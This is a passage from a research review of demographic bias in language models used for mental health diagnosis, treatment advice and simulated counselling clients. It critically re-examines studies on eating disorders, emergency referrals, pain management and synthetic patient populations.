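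The models also referred to identity less often in general, even where doing so might have helped. The instructions probably worked because a short, fixed reply has no room for theories about why someone is suffering. Such a reply is sensible in an emergency, but it amounts to referring the client to someone else, so it would not suit a service that wants to offer longer conversations. The improvement also did not extend to everyone. On the suicidal posts from Reddit, Qwen blamed disability in 3.4 per cent of its replies to disabled clients without the instructions and 2.8 per cent with them, while MedGemma's figure rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent.

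## Experiments on diagnosis and treatment advice

Diagnoses are easier to compare across groups than the warmth of replies, because researchers can count how often each group receives a given diagnosis. Most experiments on diagnosis and treatment are paired tests on vignettes. Researchers control the symptoms, so they can make a case as clear or as ambiguous as the question requires, and clinicians can judge the same text.

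Vignettes leave out much of a real assessment. The model cannot ask a follow-up question, notice that a client avoids a subject, or learn how the problem has changed over several weeks. The researcher has also picked out the relevant symptoms and usually described them in clinical language. Vignettes are therefore a poor test of whether a model would understand clients who describe depression as tiredness or pain.

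### Similar diagnoses, different treatment

Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave ten cases to four models: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical variant of Llama 3. There were two cases each of depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, eating disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each case had three versions. The first did not mention race, the second gave the patient a name that population research links with Black Americans, and the third used the same name and also stated that the patient was African American. Two psychologists compared the resulting 120 outputs and scored them for bias from 0 to 3.

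The diagnoses changed little between versions, and most of their bias scores were 1.5 or lower (Lutton, 2025, *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows*). The treatment plans changed more, and most models' plans scored 2.0 or higher in the schizophrenia and anxiety cases. TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* gives examples. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 suggested medication for a patient with ADHD, but left it out when the case stated that the patient was Black. Claude suggested guardianship, in which someone else takes legal decisions for the patient, for depression only when race was stated. Gemini put more emphasis on cutting down alcohol in anxiety cases only when the case stated that the patient was Black. Overall, NewMes-15 scored worst for bias and Gemini scored best.

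These differences are worrying, but the experiment was too small to establish how common they are. In a commentary for consultation psychiatrists in *Generative AI*, Gershengoren (2025) notes that the two raters agreed closely but their scores were still subjective. He also notes that each model answered each version only once, so differences between versions could easily arise by chance. Suppose a model suggests guardianship in 10 per cent of its plans, whatever the patient's race. The chance that it does so in the version that states race and in neither of the others is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 per cent. Across 40 combinations of model and case, about three would show this pattern by chance.

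The experiment also had no cases about White patients. A model might write a different plan whenever a case includes a name and a race, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change was specific to Black patients. The ranking of the four models has even weaker support, because it depends on small differences in score over ten cases.

In a much larger audit, Pendse and colleagues (2025) also found differences between groups that overall accuracy did not show. They took 97 psychiatric training cases with known diagnoses and changed the names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o, the most accurate of six models, found at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8 per cent of cases. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, but it was higher for women and lower for non-binary patients.

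In 70.3 per cent of cases, GPT-4o also added diagnoses that were not in the answer key. Two of these, antisocial behaviour and cultural bereavement (grief at losing one's home culture), were given only to patients of colour, and the model used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men. A rare label can appear in only one group by chance, especially if most versions of the cases describe patients of colour. Even so, a study that checked only whether the model gave the correct diagnosis would have missed these additions, which could stay in a client's record for years.

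### The eating disorder experiment

McCalla and colleagues wrote short cases about people with eating problems, each beginning with a description of the patient. The descriptions covered all 192 combinations of two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, three age groups, high or low income, fluent or limited English, and urban or non-urban home. The researchers combined each description with three writing styles and with both a clear and an ambiguous account of the symptoms, making 1,152 vignettes. Ten models, a cheaper and a more advanced one from each of five developers, each answered every vignette once, producing 11,520 outputs.

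In the clear cases, patients had lost a lot of weight, counted every calorie and still feared gaining weight after medical warnings. The models diagnosed anorexia nervosa almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, the average rate of anorexia diagnoses fell to 23.6 per cent, and diagnoses differed between groups. The models diagnosed major depression in 24.8 per cent of White patients, 62 per cent of Black patients and 71 per cent of Latine patients (a gender-neutral form of Latino). They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4 per cent of Asian patients and 25.4 per cent of White patients.

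The abstract reports that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a diagnosis of depression. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. In the ordinary sense of "likely", Black patients were 2.5 times as likely as White patients to receive the diagnosis (62 per cent compared with 24.8 per cent). Latine patients were 2.9 times as likely, although the abstract gives a figure of over nine.

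A bigger problem is that the average for White patients combines two very different results. McCalla and colleagues report that White women received the depression label in 0 of 720 outputs. Since half of the outputs about White patients were about men, the rate for White men must have been about 50 per cent.

The researchers also ran an interaction model, a regression that allows the effect of race to differ between men and women. In that model, the odds ratio for Black men compared with White men was 0.48, so Black men were less likely than White men to receive the label. The rates for the other groups can be estimated in three steps:

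1. A rate of 49.6 per cent for White men means odds of 0.496 / 0.504, or about 0.98.
2. Multiplying by 0.48 gives odds of 0.47 for Black men, which is a rate of 0.47 / 1.47, or about 32 per cent.
3. The rate for all Black patients was 62 per cent, so the rate for Black women must have been about 2 × 62 − 32, or 92 per cent.

The same method gives estimates for Latine and Asian patients.

| Ambiguous cases labelled as depression | Men | Women |
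|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 0% |
| Black | 32% | 92% |
| Latine | 94% | 48% |
| Asian | 16% | 14% |

Apart from the figures for White patients, these rates are approximate, because the regression also adjusts for the patient's other traits and for differences between models. The four estimates for men average 48 per cent, close to the published rate of 49.1 per cent for all men.

The headline result therefore applies only to women. Black women received the depression label far more often than White women, while Black men received it less often than White men. The researchers stress that race affected the depression label in the same direction in all ten models, but those results also average men and women together. A service that relied on the headline result might watch for overdiagnosis of depression in Black men and overlook Latine men, who received the label almost every time.

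By the same calculation, the models diagnosed anorexia in only about 15 per cent of White women and gave the rest another label. The researchers' remaining categories include avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder, in which people eat too little without worrying about their weight, and adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event. The results therefore do not show that the models recognised anorexia in White women and mistook it for depression in everyone else.

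A split this sharp also raises doubts about the vignettes. Ten models from five developers would all have had to rule out depression for every White woman while diagnosing it in half of the White men with the same symptoms. The article describes the ambiguous cases in two different ways. Some phrases it quotes are about patients who "seem preoccupied with monitoring intake", but the ambiguous case it prints in full describes a withdrawn young man with flat emotions who "denies preoccupation with food or weight". This case sounds much more like depression.

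If some groups had more cases of the second kind, the regression would count a difference in symptoms as an effect of race or gender. The researchers state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair and that the whole set was balanced, which should prevent this. But their main regression pools all the vignettes and does not directly compare the two in each pair. They have published the full set, so another team could check whether every group received the same texts.

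The form of the question probably enlarged the differences too. Models had to give one diagnosis, with no explanation or alternatives. If a model gives depression a probability of 55 per cent for one patient and 45 per cent for another, the two assessments are close, but a single label doesn't show this. The researchers also set the temperature to 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely answer. If a model chose between two labels in one step, this setting would turn 55 per cent into about 88 per cent and 45 per cent into about 12 per cent, so a 10-point difference in probability would become a 76-point difference in how often the model diagnosed depression.

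The prompt gave three example diagnoses, including major depressive disorder and anorexia nervosa. The examples were the same for every demographic group, so they could not have created a disparity alone. But they may have led models to choose one of those two diagnoses when they would otherwise have chosen another, such as adjustment disorder.

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o sentences describing ADHD symptoms and had it assign each one to "women", "men" or "basketball", an unrelated word included as a check. They warn that a forced choice like this can produce an apparent preference even if the model does not associate the symptom with either gender. GPT-4o generally leaned towards women when the options were "women" and "men", but its answers were closer to even, or to the proportions in a clinical sample,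 when the options were first names.

The ambiguous eating disorder cases had no correct answer, so the experiment can show that diagnoses differed between groups but not which groups received worse ones. If the right diagnosis was anorexia, a Black woman labelled as depressed might miss treatment for a dangerous illness, but if it was depression, the White women were worse off. Either way, a consistent difference between patients with identical symptoms is a bias.

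Smaller effects in the same data may be more trustworthy, because they are averaged over every race and both genders. The models diagnosed anorexia in 20.1 per cent of low-income patients and 27.2 per cent of high-income patients. They diagnosed depression in 46.1 per cent of low-income patients and 40.4 per cent of high-income patients. This fits the stereotype that eating disorders affect the wealthy. The models were also slightly less likely to diagnose anorexia, and slightly more likely to diagnose depression, when the patient had limited English.

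Most of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, were old when the article appeared in September 2026. The newest Claude model was Sonnet 4, from 2025. The researchers chose models that the public and low-budget services commonly use, but they acknowledge that leaving out GPT-5 was a limitation of their data collection. Paying for a more advanced model changed the diagnoses considerably. Claude 3 Haiku diagnosed anorexia in 45.6 per cent of the ambiguous cases, compared with 12.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.

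### Mental health assessments in emergency cases

A model can also suggest mental health care to people who have not asked for it and do not need it. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested this with 500 invented emergency cases, mostly about physical complaints such as chest or stomach pain. Nine models answered four questions about each case: how urgent it was, what tests the patient needed, where to treat the patient, and whether to arrange a mental health assessment. Each case appeared once without a demographic label and once with each of 23 labels.

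The labels affected answers about mental health assessment far more than answers to the other questions. The researchers measured how far each group's average answer was from the answer for unlabelled patients, as a percentage of the full scale. On urgency, tests and place of treatment, no model's average difference exceeded 2.4 per cent. On mental health assessment, the differences ranged from 2.2 per cent for a small Gemma model to 22.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 25.0 per cent for a Qwen model. The models were most likely to recommend the assessment for homeless, gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender patients.

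One patient was a 45-year-old whose lower back hurt after lifting a heavy box. When the case included no demographic label, most of the models did not recommend a mental health assessment. At least five of the nine recommended one when the case described the patient as gay or lesbian, bisexual, non-binary or transgender. Two physicians reviewed this and similar cases and found no clinical reason for an assessment.

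The label "heterosexual" had the same effect on the patient with back pain, and on four of the five published examples. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexuality at all in a note about back pain, since a model could reasonably infer that the doctor had a reason to record it. This cannot explain the whole effect, because the models recommended assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about 32 per cent more often than for heterosexual ones.

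GPT-4o often justified its recommendation on the grounds that such patients are more vulnerable to mental illness and that doctors tend to overlook it. Rates of depression are higher among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, and some patients might welcome a few questions about how they are coping. But one of the published cases was a 70-year-old with severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of a torn artery. Suggesting that the problem is psychological could distract from urgent treatment. When the researchers challenged GPT-4o about 40 such recommendations, it withdrew 24 of them. Chat models often change their answers when users challenge them, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about why GPT-4o made the recommendations.

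The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, had 1,000 cases, 32 labelled versions of each and more than 1.7 million outputs. One widely repeated finding is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but summaries differ on what that rate is compared with. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares these groups with other patients, whereas Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated. The first comparison would measure a disparity between groups, and the second would measure overuse, which could be equally high in other groups.

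A newer model did worse on this question. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups in all 500 emergency cases, regardless of symptoms. GPT-4o's rates for comparable groups were between 41 and 73 per cent.

Studies in other specialties found weaker or opposite effects. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports odds ratios of about 1.5 for recommending a mental health assessment to Black transgender women and low-income patients with bowel complaints, and about 1.6 for Black homeless patients. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), twelve models answered questions about 100 dizzy patients, ten times for each version of each case. In the ambiguous cases, the models were 12.2 percentage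 points less likely to refer Black transgender women to mental health care than patients with no label, and 7.7 points less likely to refer homeless patients.

Anxiety is a common cause of dizziness, so a mental health referral makes more sense for some of these patients than for someone with a strained back. If models refer marginalised patients to mental health care more often when they don't need it and less often when they might, those patients get worse care in both cases. But the two experiments used different models, cases and questions, and no one has tested this explanation directly. For now, the evidence does not support a general rule that language models over-refer marginalised people to mental health services.

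### Studies that found little or no difference

In the review by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 22 of 24 studies found bias, but the review's table suggests that null results are more common than that count implies. According to the table's summaries, GPT-4 and Google Bard showed no discernible gender bias in recognising emotions, GPT-3.5 showed no significant racial bias in writing about healthcare, and GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race. A fourth study found minimal bias in translations for Hispanic patients.

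The counts for race also seem too high. Omar and colleagues report that 10 of 11 studies found racial or ethnic bias, but their table includes two that found no significant racial bias and a third that found bias by age but not race. The difference may come from how the reviewers defined a positive result. The review also covers tasks other than diagnosis, including recommendation letters, legal text and pictures of doctors, so its 92 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often models show bias in diagnosis.

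*Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making* reports an early experiment in which ChatGPT recommended psychotherapy for mild depression in at least 95 per cent of cases. Its advice did not differ significantly between blue-collar and white-collar workers. This is reassuring about simple cases that guidelines cover well, but there is little room for a difference to appear when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer.

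The pain audit is a stronger null result, although it concerns physical illness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 17 models in 24 configurations, with race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of its two experiments was significant after correction for multiple testing. For every comparison of rated pain, the results ruled out a gap of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The few differences that remained significant under a less strict correction, within a single model, favoured Black patients.

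The result for opioid drugs was less certain, because the smaller experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses from one configuration and 93 per cent from another.

### Does ambiguity explain when bias appears?

Many of these results would make sense if models relied on a patient's group mainly when the symptoms left them unsure. Suppose that a model adds up the evidence for a diagnosis, and that the patient's group adds a little more:

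log-odds of the diagnosis = weight of the symptoms + weight of the demographic cue

If a demographic cue adds 0.5 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), it raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 62 per cent, but a probability of 99 per cent only to about 99.4 per cent. The model gives the cue the same weight in both cases, but a researcher would notice the effect only in the first. A test that uses textbook cases, where the model is nearly certain, can therefore miss that the model treats groups quite differently in uncertain cases.

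The eating disorder experiment fits this account, since the same descriptions of patients made no visible difference in the clear cases. The dizziness experiment provides better evidence because it compared the sizes of the gaps directly and repeated every question. Tessler and colleagues found that differences in mental health referrals were largest when the diagnosis was uncertain and shrank when the case included clearer diagnostic information. This account could also explain why Bouguettaya and colleagues saw more change in treatment plans than in diagnoses. A typical case of schizophrenia may have only one plausible diagnosis, but a clinician can choose among many reasonable treatment plans.

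Ambiguity explains the emergency cases less well. A back strained by lifting a box does not suggest a mental health problem, yet several models recommended a mental health assessment when the case description included the patient's sexuality. GPT-5's rate of 100 per cent is even harder to explain as a slight bias in uncertain cases. Models may have learned a direct rule that certain groups need mental health support, whatever their symptoms. More clinical detail would do little to correct such a rule.

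Uncertainty does not always produce bias. Pain has no objective test, and the models in the pain audit disagreed widely about opioids, but their answers did not clearly differ by race. A stereotype can more easily affect the answer when a case is ambiguous, but only if the model has learned one that bears on the decision.

This matters for counselling because clients often arrive with vague or mixed problems, especially at a first conversation. A developer who tests an intake system only on clear cases could badly underestimate its bias. Collecting more information before the system suggests a diagnosis should help if the model is using the client's demographic group to choose between equally plausible diagnoses. Letting the model list several possibilities would also help, since a clinician could then see both depression and an eating disorder on the list.

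Asking models to reason before they answer may also reduce differences between groups. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with a basic prompt, and in none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Radiology cases have correct answers that a model can reason towards, so this kind of prompt may not work as well for a client whose symptoms fit two diagnoses equally.

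Bouguettaya, Pendse, McCalla and their colleagues tested no models released in 2026 in their experiments on psychiatric cases. The closest evidence on newer models comes from other fields. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, on dental X-rays. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of the patient's sex. Claude rated women's outlook better by 0.043 points on a five-point scale, which is too small a difference to matter for most patients.

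Wang, Liu and colleagues asked similarly recent chatbots questions about childhood obesity and found much larger differences. Their questions gave the chatbots only a demographic trait on which to base a choice, whereas an X-ray contains plenty of evidence about the patient's teeth.

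## Simulated clients and synthetic counselling sessions

A vignette can't show how a model handles a whole conversation. Researchers need transcripts for that, but real counselling transcripts are scarce because privacy rules limit who may read them and preparing them for research is expensive. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* that this scarcity has made invented conversations an attractive substitute.

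A simulated client is a language model told to play a person seeking help. Trainee counsellors practise on simulated clients, and developers test chatbots with them. If a model also plays the counsellor, the result is a synthetic session, which developers can use to train another model.

In *PATIENTACT*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) built simulated clients in stages. A program first draws a gender, age group, cultural background and type of occupation from set probabilities, along with a core belief, such as "I am unlovable". A language model then writes the client's history and changes any demographic details that clash with it, for example if the client is a child but the history includes a drinking problem. Finally, it adds typical thoughts, triggers and coping habits. During the conversation, the client reveals painful memories only when a running trust score is high enough. Annotators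 with a background in psychology rated the profiles 4.4 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility.

### Where a stereotype can enter

Stereotypes can enter a simulated session as early as the persona, the text that tells the model whom to play. The rules behind the dataset *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (2025) made clients in their sixties often widowed, retired and living alone. Some people that age do live this way, but a trainee who met only such clients would get a bleak picture of old age. Having a model write the persona may not help. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites earlier work in which model-written personas often relied on stereotypes and were less nuanced than those written by people. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, cites a definition of caricature as "individuation plus exaggeration", meaning that a simulated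 group stands out from others and its supposed traits are overdone. The source of that definition also found that simulations of marginalised groups were the most prone to caricature.

The choice of symptoms can also make simulated clients too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 models by having them fill in questionnaires as patients of a stated severity. Real people with the same total score differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients did. At high scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, 10 to 15 per cent of real people's answers were "not at all", compared with at most 4.5 per cent of the models' answers. The simulated patients tended to have every symptom to some degree, so an older man who is exhausted and sleeps badly but doesn't feel sad would hardly ever appear among them. Even students told to fake an injury for money gave a more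 realistic mix of answers than any of the models.

The way a simulated client talks can also introduce stereotypes. The simulator in *ResidencyRL* (2026), built for general medicine, adjusts a patient's vocabulary to a demographic profile. A patient with low health literacy might mention "the little white heart pill" instead of atenolol. Some real patients talk like this, but the wording becomes a stereotype if the model assigns low health literacy to patients because of their ethnicity or income.

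The simulated counsellor can also introduce a stereotype. In CACTUS, one of the synthetic datasets that Gong and colleagues examined, a single model wrote both sides of each conversation. If the counsellor it writes attributes an immigrant's distress to immigration, as in the replies that Goel and colleagues collected, the model can also write a client who agrees, whereas a real client could object. Sabour and colleagues note that simulated clients tend to accept a counsellor's interpretations without resistance, so a wrong guess would appear in the session as good counselling. This risk follows from the method, but these studies did not measure how often it happens.

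### A population that matches no real one

Keough tested whether simulated people together form a realistic population. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 each received descriptions of 120 demographic cohorts, covering every combination of five racial groups, four gender identities (cisgender and transgender men and women), three income levels, and being single or married. Each description came in two versions, one like a clinician's intake record and one in the first person. Keough instructed the models to give answers that were statistically likely for such a person in the United States. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 28,800 responses.

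The main outcome was the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Keough compared the average scores for cisgender personas with the 2005 to 2018 averages from NHANES, a US government health survey.

| Group | Survey average | Simulated average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
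| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | 4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | 3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

Every group of personas scored far too high for depression. Low-income personas had the largest excess, partly because they were compared with low-income adults in general. Their description also mentioned Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and low-income adults on Medicaid report more depression than other low-income adults. When Keough compared the personas with low-income adults on Medicaid, the excess fell to 4.21 points, about the same as for White personas.

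The cases looked plausible individually. A high-scoring response should include at least one of the two core symptoms of depression, low mood and loss of interest. Of the 9,590 responses that scored 10 or more, 97.3 per cent did, compared with about 90 per cent expected by chance. However, this check is fairly lenient, and no clinician reviewed the cases. GLM-4.7 did no better than chance.

The simulated population's depression scores differed from those of real adults in distribution as well as overall level. About 18 per cent of the simulated cisgender people scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 7.5 per cent of real adults. None of their 14,400 responses scored 20 or more, whereas about one in 170 real adults does. A developer who tested a chatbot on this simulated population would see too many moderate cases and no severe ones.

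The models also failed to reproduce some real differences between racial groups. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults, and Hispanic adults scored 0.24 points higher. When Keough compared simulated personas that differed only in race, the gaps were −0.13 and −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The −0.13 average for Black personas combines a smaller gap of about 0.2 points in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini with reversed gaps of about −0.4 in Gemini-3-Flash and −0.6 in GLM-4.7. The models did reproduce the lower average for Asian adults, and may have exaggerated the difference.

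Keough warns that anyone who looked for racial disparities in such a population would wrongly conclude that there were none. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the simulated pairs had equal incomes, while Black Americans have lower incomes on average than White Americans. In the survey, low-income adults scored about 2 points higher than high-income ones. If the share of people with low rather than high incomes were 16 percentage points larger among Black adults than among White adults, that alone would produce a racial gap of about 0.33 points. An accurate model would then show no racial gap between personas with equal incomes. Keough acknowledges that the simulated mix of race and income differs from the real one. In a synthetic population with realistic incomes, the models could even overstate the racial gap, because they exaggerate the gap between income groups.

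### Why subtracting a constant fails

Subtracting 4 points from every score would roughly cancel the average excess, but low-income personas would still score 1.48 points too high and high-income ones 1.25 points too low. The gap between Black and White personas would not change, because both averages would fall by the same amount. No cisgender persona would score above 15, so their scores would fall even further short of the range for severe depression.

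Shrinking every score by the same proportion would not correct the simulated income gaps either, because they are exaggerated by different amounts. The simulated gap between low and middle incomes is about three times the real one, while the gap between middle and high incomes is about one and a half times the real one.

A developer could instead adjust separately for each race, gender and income level. This would correct the average for each group but not for combinations of traits. When Keough added up the separate effects of each trait, the sums differed from the actual cohort scores by about 0.4 points in either direction. Among high-income personas, cisgender men scored 0.46 points above the sum and transgender women scored 0.39 points below it.

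Even 120 separate corrections would change only the totals. The correlations between symptoms also differed across personas, especially between income levels and between transgender and cisgender personas, even when Keough matched the cohorts on severity. Fatigue and worthlessness had a correlation of −0.23 in low-income personas, compared with −0.03 in high-income ones. Keough picked this pair because it showed the largest difference, so the overall pattern is better evidence than the example. The totals were also unstable, since running the same prompt twice gave a different severity band about a third of the time.

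### How far the result reaches

The four models were cheap ones that a high-volume service might have used around the start of 2026, and stronger models may do better. The prompt named the questionnaires without showing their questions, and the models produced only numbers. A model that gets these numbers wrong could still play a convincing client in conversation, or it could do even worse there.

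The survey baseline is old, and reported depression has since risen. Using figures for 2021 to 2023 reduces each excess by about 0.9 to 1.3 points but eliminates none. The prompt also asked for a "standardized patient", and people who see a doctor tend to score higher than the general public. Keough estimates that between 1.4 and 2.4 points of the average excess would remain if the comparison were with ordinary primary-care patients. The direction of the error is therefore much more certain than its size. *The Average Patient* found a similar exaggeration without any demographic cue. Models told that a patient was mildly depressed gave a median PHQ-9 score of 12, although the mild range is 5 to 9.

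No suitable national benchmark exists for transgender people. A US survey asked about both depression and gender identity in 2022, but no released file contains both sets of answers. Simulated transgender women averaged 10.14 points and cisgender women 7.41, while transgender men averaged 9.93 and cisgender men 6.57. The gap between transgender and cisgender personas ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash. At least one model must be badly wrong, but Keough could not tell which. The test included no non-binary personas.

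### Invented accounts and human ones

Written accounts can show what a simulated client would talk about, which a questionnaire cannot. In *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity*, Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write 3,120 accounts of the main source of stress in a depressed person's life, specifying the person's race (one of four groups) and gender (one of two). They compared these with 2,607 answers to a similar question from patients diagnosed with depression or psychosis.

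Many of the patterns in GPT-3's invented accounts matched those in the real patients' answers. In both, health and relationships came up more for women, and school came up more for Asian writers. But money was a more common worry for women among the real patients and for men in the invented accounts. GPT-3 also wrote about racism and police violence, especially when writing as Black men, and about immigration, especially when writing as Hispanic people. Neither was a topic in the earlier analysis of the patients' answers.

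This looks like caricature, but the sample and the prompts could also explain it. Only 221 of the human answers, about 8 per cent, came from Black patients, compared with a quarter of the invented accounts. A program that sorts text into a limited number of topics could easily have missed a worry that mattered to some of those patients. The difference in prompts probably mattered more. Nobody asked the patients to speak as members of a group, whereas GPT-3 had to act as, for instance, a Black man who was feeling depressed, which gave it little to write about besides race and gender.

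GPT-3 is long out of date. Its accounts never mentioned suicide or self-harm, although real patients do, and the researchers suggest that restrictions on the model may explain this. They advise against using the generated accounts to supplement human data.

Comparisons of whole conversations have found other differences, though not between demographic groups. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) compared practice chats in which German students played the client (64 chats) with chats in which the model Mixtral did (74 chats). The students used 59 per cent of their sentences to explain the problem, compared with 45 per cent for the model, which moved on to solutions sooner. The students were acting too, so real clients might differ from both.

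*CounselTraj* (2026) likewise found that synthetic clients supply a lot of detail from the start, cooperate too readily and seldom give short answers. This could matter more for some groups than others. A client who has faced discrimination in health services may say little until they begin to trust the counsellor, and a model trained on talkative, agreeable clients would have few examples of this to learn from.

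Gong and colleagues compared synthetic sessions with real chats between people in distress and trained peer supporters. In the real chats, what the supporter did helped predict how the client would feel next. This link was much weaker in the synthetic sessions, and detailed instructions did little to strengthen it, even with recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If a simulated client's mood barely depends on the reply, a model trained on these sessions is unlikely to learn that a careless assumption about someone's culture can make them feel worse.

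Simulations can also fail to convey the client's demographic group. The trainees in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) correctly identified a simulated patient's gender and occupation, but recognised ethnicity only inconsistently. That may be a good sign if the model avoided clichés, but it also means that a developer cannot assume a test has covered an ethnic group just because the persona names it.

### Who appears in synthetic datasets

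*Thousand Voices of Trauma* describes 500 invented clients aged 18 to 80, with an average age of 49. Of these, 247 were men, 222 were women and 31 were non-binary. The dataset does not match its design, which set probabilities of 50 per cent male and 49 per cent female and would leave about five clients of any other gender.

Developers can also count variety without checking who is represented. For *Graph2Counsel* (2026), researchers generated ten client profiles from each psychological case map, and each set of ten had, on average, 9.99 different surnames and 2.16 different genders. Ten different surnames could all belong to one ethnic group, and the counts do not show how the clients compare with any real population. *CARE-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated clients for testing models, does aim for a balance of genders and ages, and its developers suggest using it to look for bias.

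Using real material does not guarantee balance either. *MentalChat16K* (2025) combines synthetic conversations with real ones from hospice patients' caregivers, most of whom were White women. It specifies the synthetic conversations by topic, following the mix of topics on a counselling website. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) warns that its virtual patient carries over any demographic imbalance in the therapy sessions it is based on. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) gives its simulated clients demographic traits but leaves systematic checks across groups to future work.

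### Effects on trainees and trained models

*The Average Patient* cites a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors in which practising with simulated clients changed their measured skills. In Rudolph and colleagues' chats, trainees used 36 per cent of their sentences to reflect facts back to simulated clients, compared with 26 per cent with human role-players. They also steered the conversation about half as much. It is unknown whether these habits last or lead trainees to treat some groups differently.

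Training a model on invented patients can improve it overall. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemini model on 48,243 synthetic cases, with demographics drawn from population data. Clinicians did not review the cases individually. Psychiatrists played patients in conversations with the trained and untrained versions, and other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. The trained version scored higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs.

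An average gain of this kind could still hide a group that gained nothing, and simulated tests would be a poor way to find it. When Schmidgall and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated patients and a model judge, the gain was about three times as large. The gains on individual cases also had almost no correlation with what the psychiatrists had found (0.09). A developer could therefore use simulated patients to choose the better model and still be wrong about which patients it helps.

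It is reasonable to infer that stereotypes in synthetic sessions make a counselling model trained on them treat groups unequally, since models learn the patterns in their training text and the retraining experiments have shown gender bias growing in this way. However, none of the studies described here tested this directly. A direct test would train the same model on real and on synthetic sessions, then compare how well each version served different groups.

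Real data can make simulated clients more varied. In *The Average Patient*, interviews regained half to two-thirds of the missing variation when the model had a real person's symptom pattern to put into words. To do the same for a demographic group, developers would need symptom patterns from enough real people in that group, and these are hardest to find for groups that surveys leave out.

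## Tests of models that analyse what clients say

Researchers need the words of real people, not simulated clients, to test whether a model understands how people describe distress. They collect posts, interviews or recordings from people who have also filled in a depression questionnaire, and check how well the model predicts the questionnaire result from the words. In other tests, researchers ask a model to name an emotion or rate a session, and compare its answers with human raters' answers. The model does not reply to anyone in these tests, so the main concern is that it may make more mistakes about some groups than about others.

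### Why a marker can fail in another group

A marker is a measurable feature of speech or writing that tends to change with an illness. A well-known marker of depression is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which psychologists link to a preoccupation with one's own negative thoughts. The link is weak, but many studies have found it. According to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a meta-analysis suggested that the link was equally present across ages and genders, in speech and writing, and in private and public language.

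A marker of depression learned from one group can mislead in another. Suppose "I" and similar words make up 5 per cent of the words clients in group A use when they are well and 7 per cent when they are depressed, so a developer sets the cut-off at 6 per cent. If the figures for group B are 7 and 9 per cent, the tool will flag nearly everyone, but the developer can fix this with a separate cut-off of 8 per cent. If the figure for group B is 7 per cent whether or not clients are depressed, no cut-off will work and the developer has to find a different marker.

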